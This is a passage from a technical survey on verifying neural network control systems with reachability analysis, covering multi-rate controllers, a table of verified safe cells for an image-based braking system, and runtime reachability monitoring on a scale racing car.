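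The self-triggered version, which calculates the next transmission time in advance, sent 218 to 222 measurements in three runs, or one every 36 ms on average. The convergence guarantee is a theorem, but these transmission counts come from individual simulations.

Neither work computes a reachable set. A reachability tool could treat the trigger as a guard, but the set of states would then split, as it does when a plant changes mode between samples. Checking the trigger at fixed ticks makes the splits easier to handle, because they happen at known times.

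### Networks that run at several rates

There appears to be no general reachability method yet for neural systems with several rates. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues describe their continuous-time analysis as a step towards verifying "multi-frequency controllers", but they analyse only one control loop. Ma and colleagues mention a reachability method for distributed neural loops, which they class as time-triggered.

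Existing work on different rates mostly compares separate versions of one controller. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) examines a braking system whose network receives images 5, 10 or 20 times a second. The method divides the states into cells and can analyse one, two or three control periods at once. When it analyses several periods together, it rounds the results to whole cells less often.

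| Control frequency | Safe cells, one period at a time | Two periods | Three periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Hz | 0 | 384 | 2,669 |
| 10 Hz | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 |
| 20 Hz | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 |

Here the fastest controller was the easiest to verify, whereas for the taxiing aircraft a higher fixed frequency made verification harder. The gain in precision required a lot of computation. At 10 Hz, the analysis took 125 hours of graphics-processor time for single periods and 374 hours for three at once. Each row covers a system with one rate, so the table does not show what would happen if a 5 Hz network and a 20 Hz controller acted on the same brakes.

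For the robot with the 50 ms network and the 20 ms controller, continuization may be the simplest approach, because it requires only the maximum age of the data, not the order of the updates. The motor command depends on a speed reading that is at most 20 ms old and a position reading that is at most 70 ms old, however the two clocks are aligned. If the robot moves at up to 1 m/s, the position reading is wrong by at most 7 cm. A network whose output changes by at most 2 m/s per metre would then set a target speed that is wrong by at most 0.14 m/s. Clock drift would add only a few thousandths of a millisecond to these ages. Nobody seems to have tried continuization on a neural system with two rates.

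A faster program can also check the network's commands during operation. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) do this on a one-tenth-scale racing car in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*. Their program computes where the car could go in the next moments under the current command, and hands control to a safety controller if that region touches an obstacle. The program does not need to analyse the network, so the method works with any controller. The prediction assumes that other cars keep their speed and direction. After the switch, the car is safe only if the safety controller can still avoid a collision.
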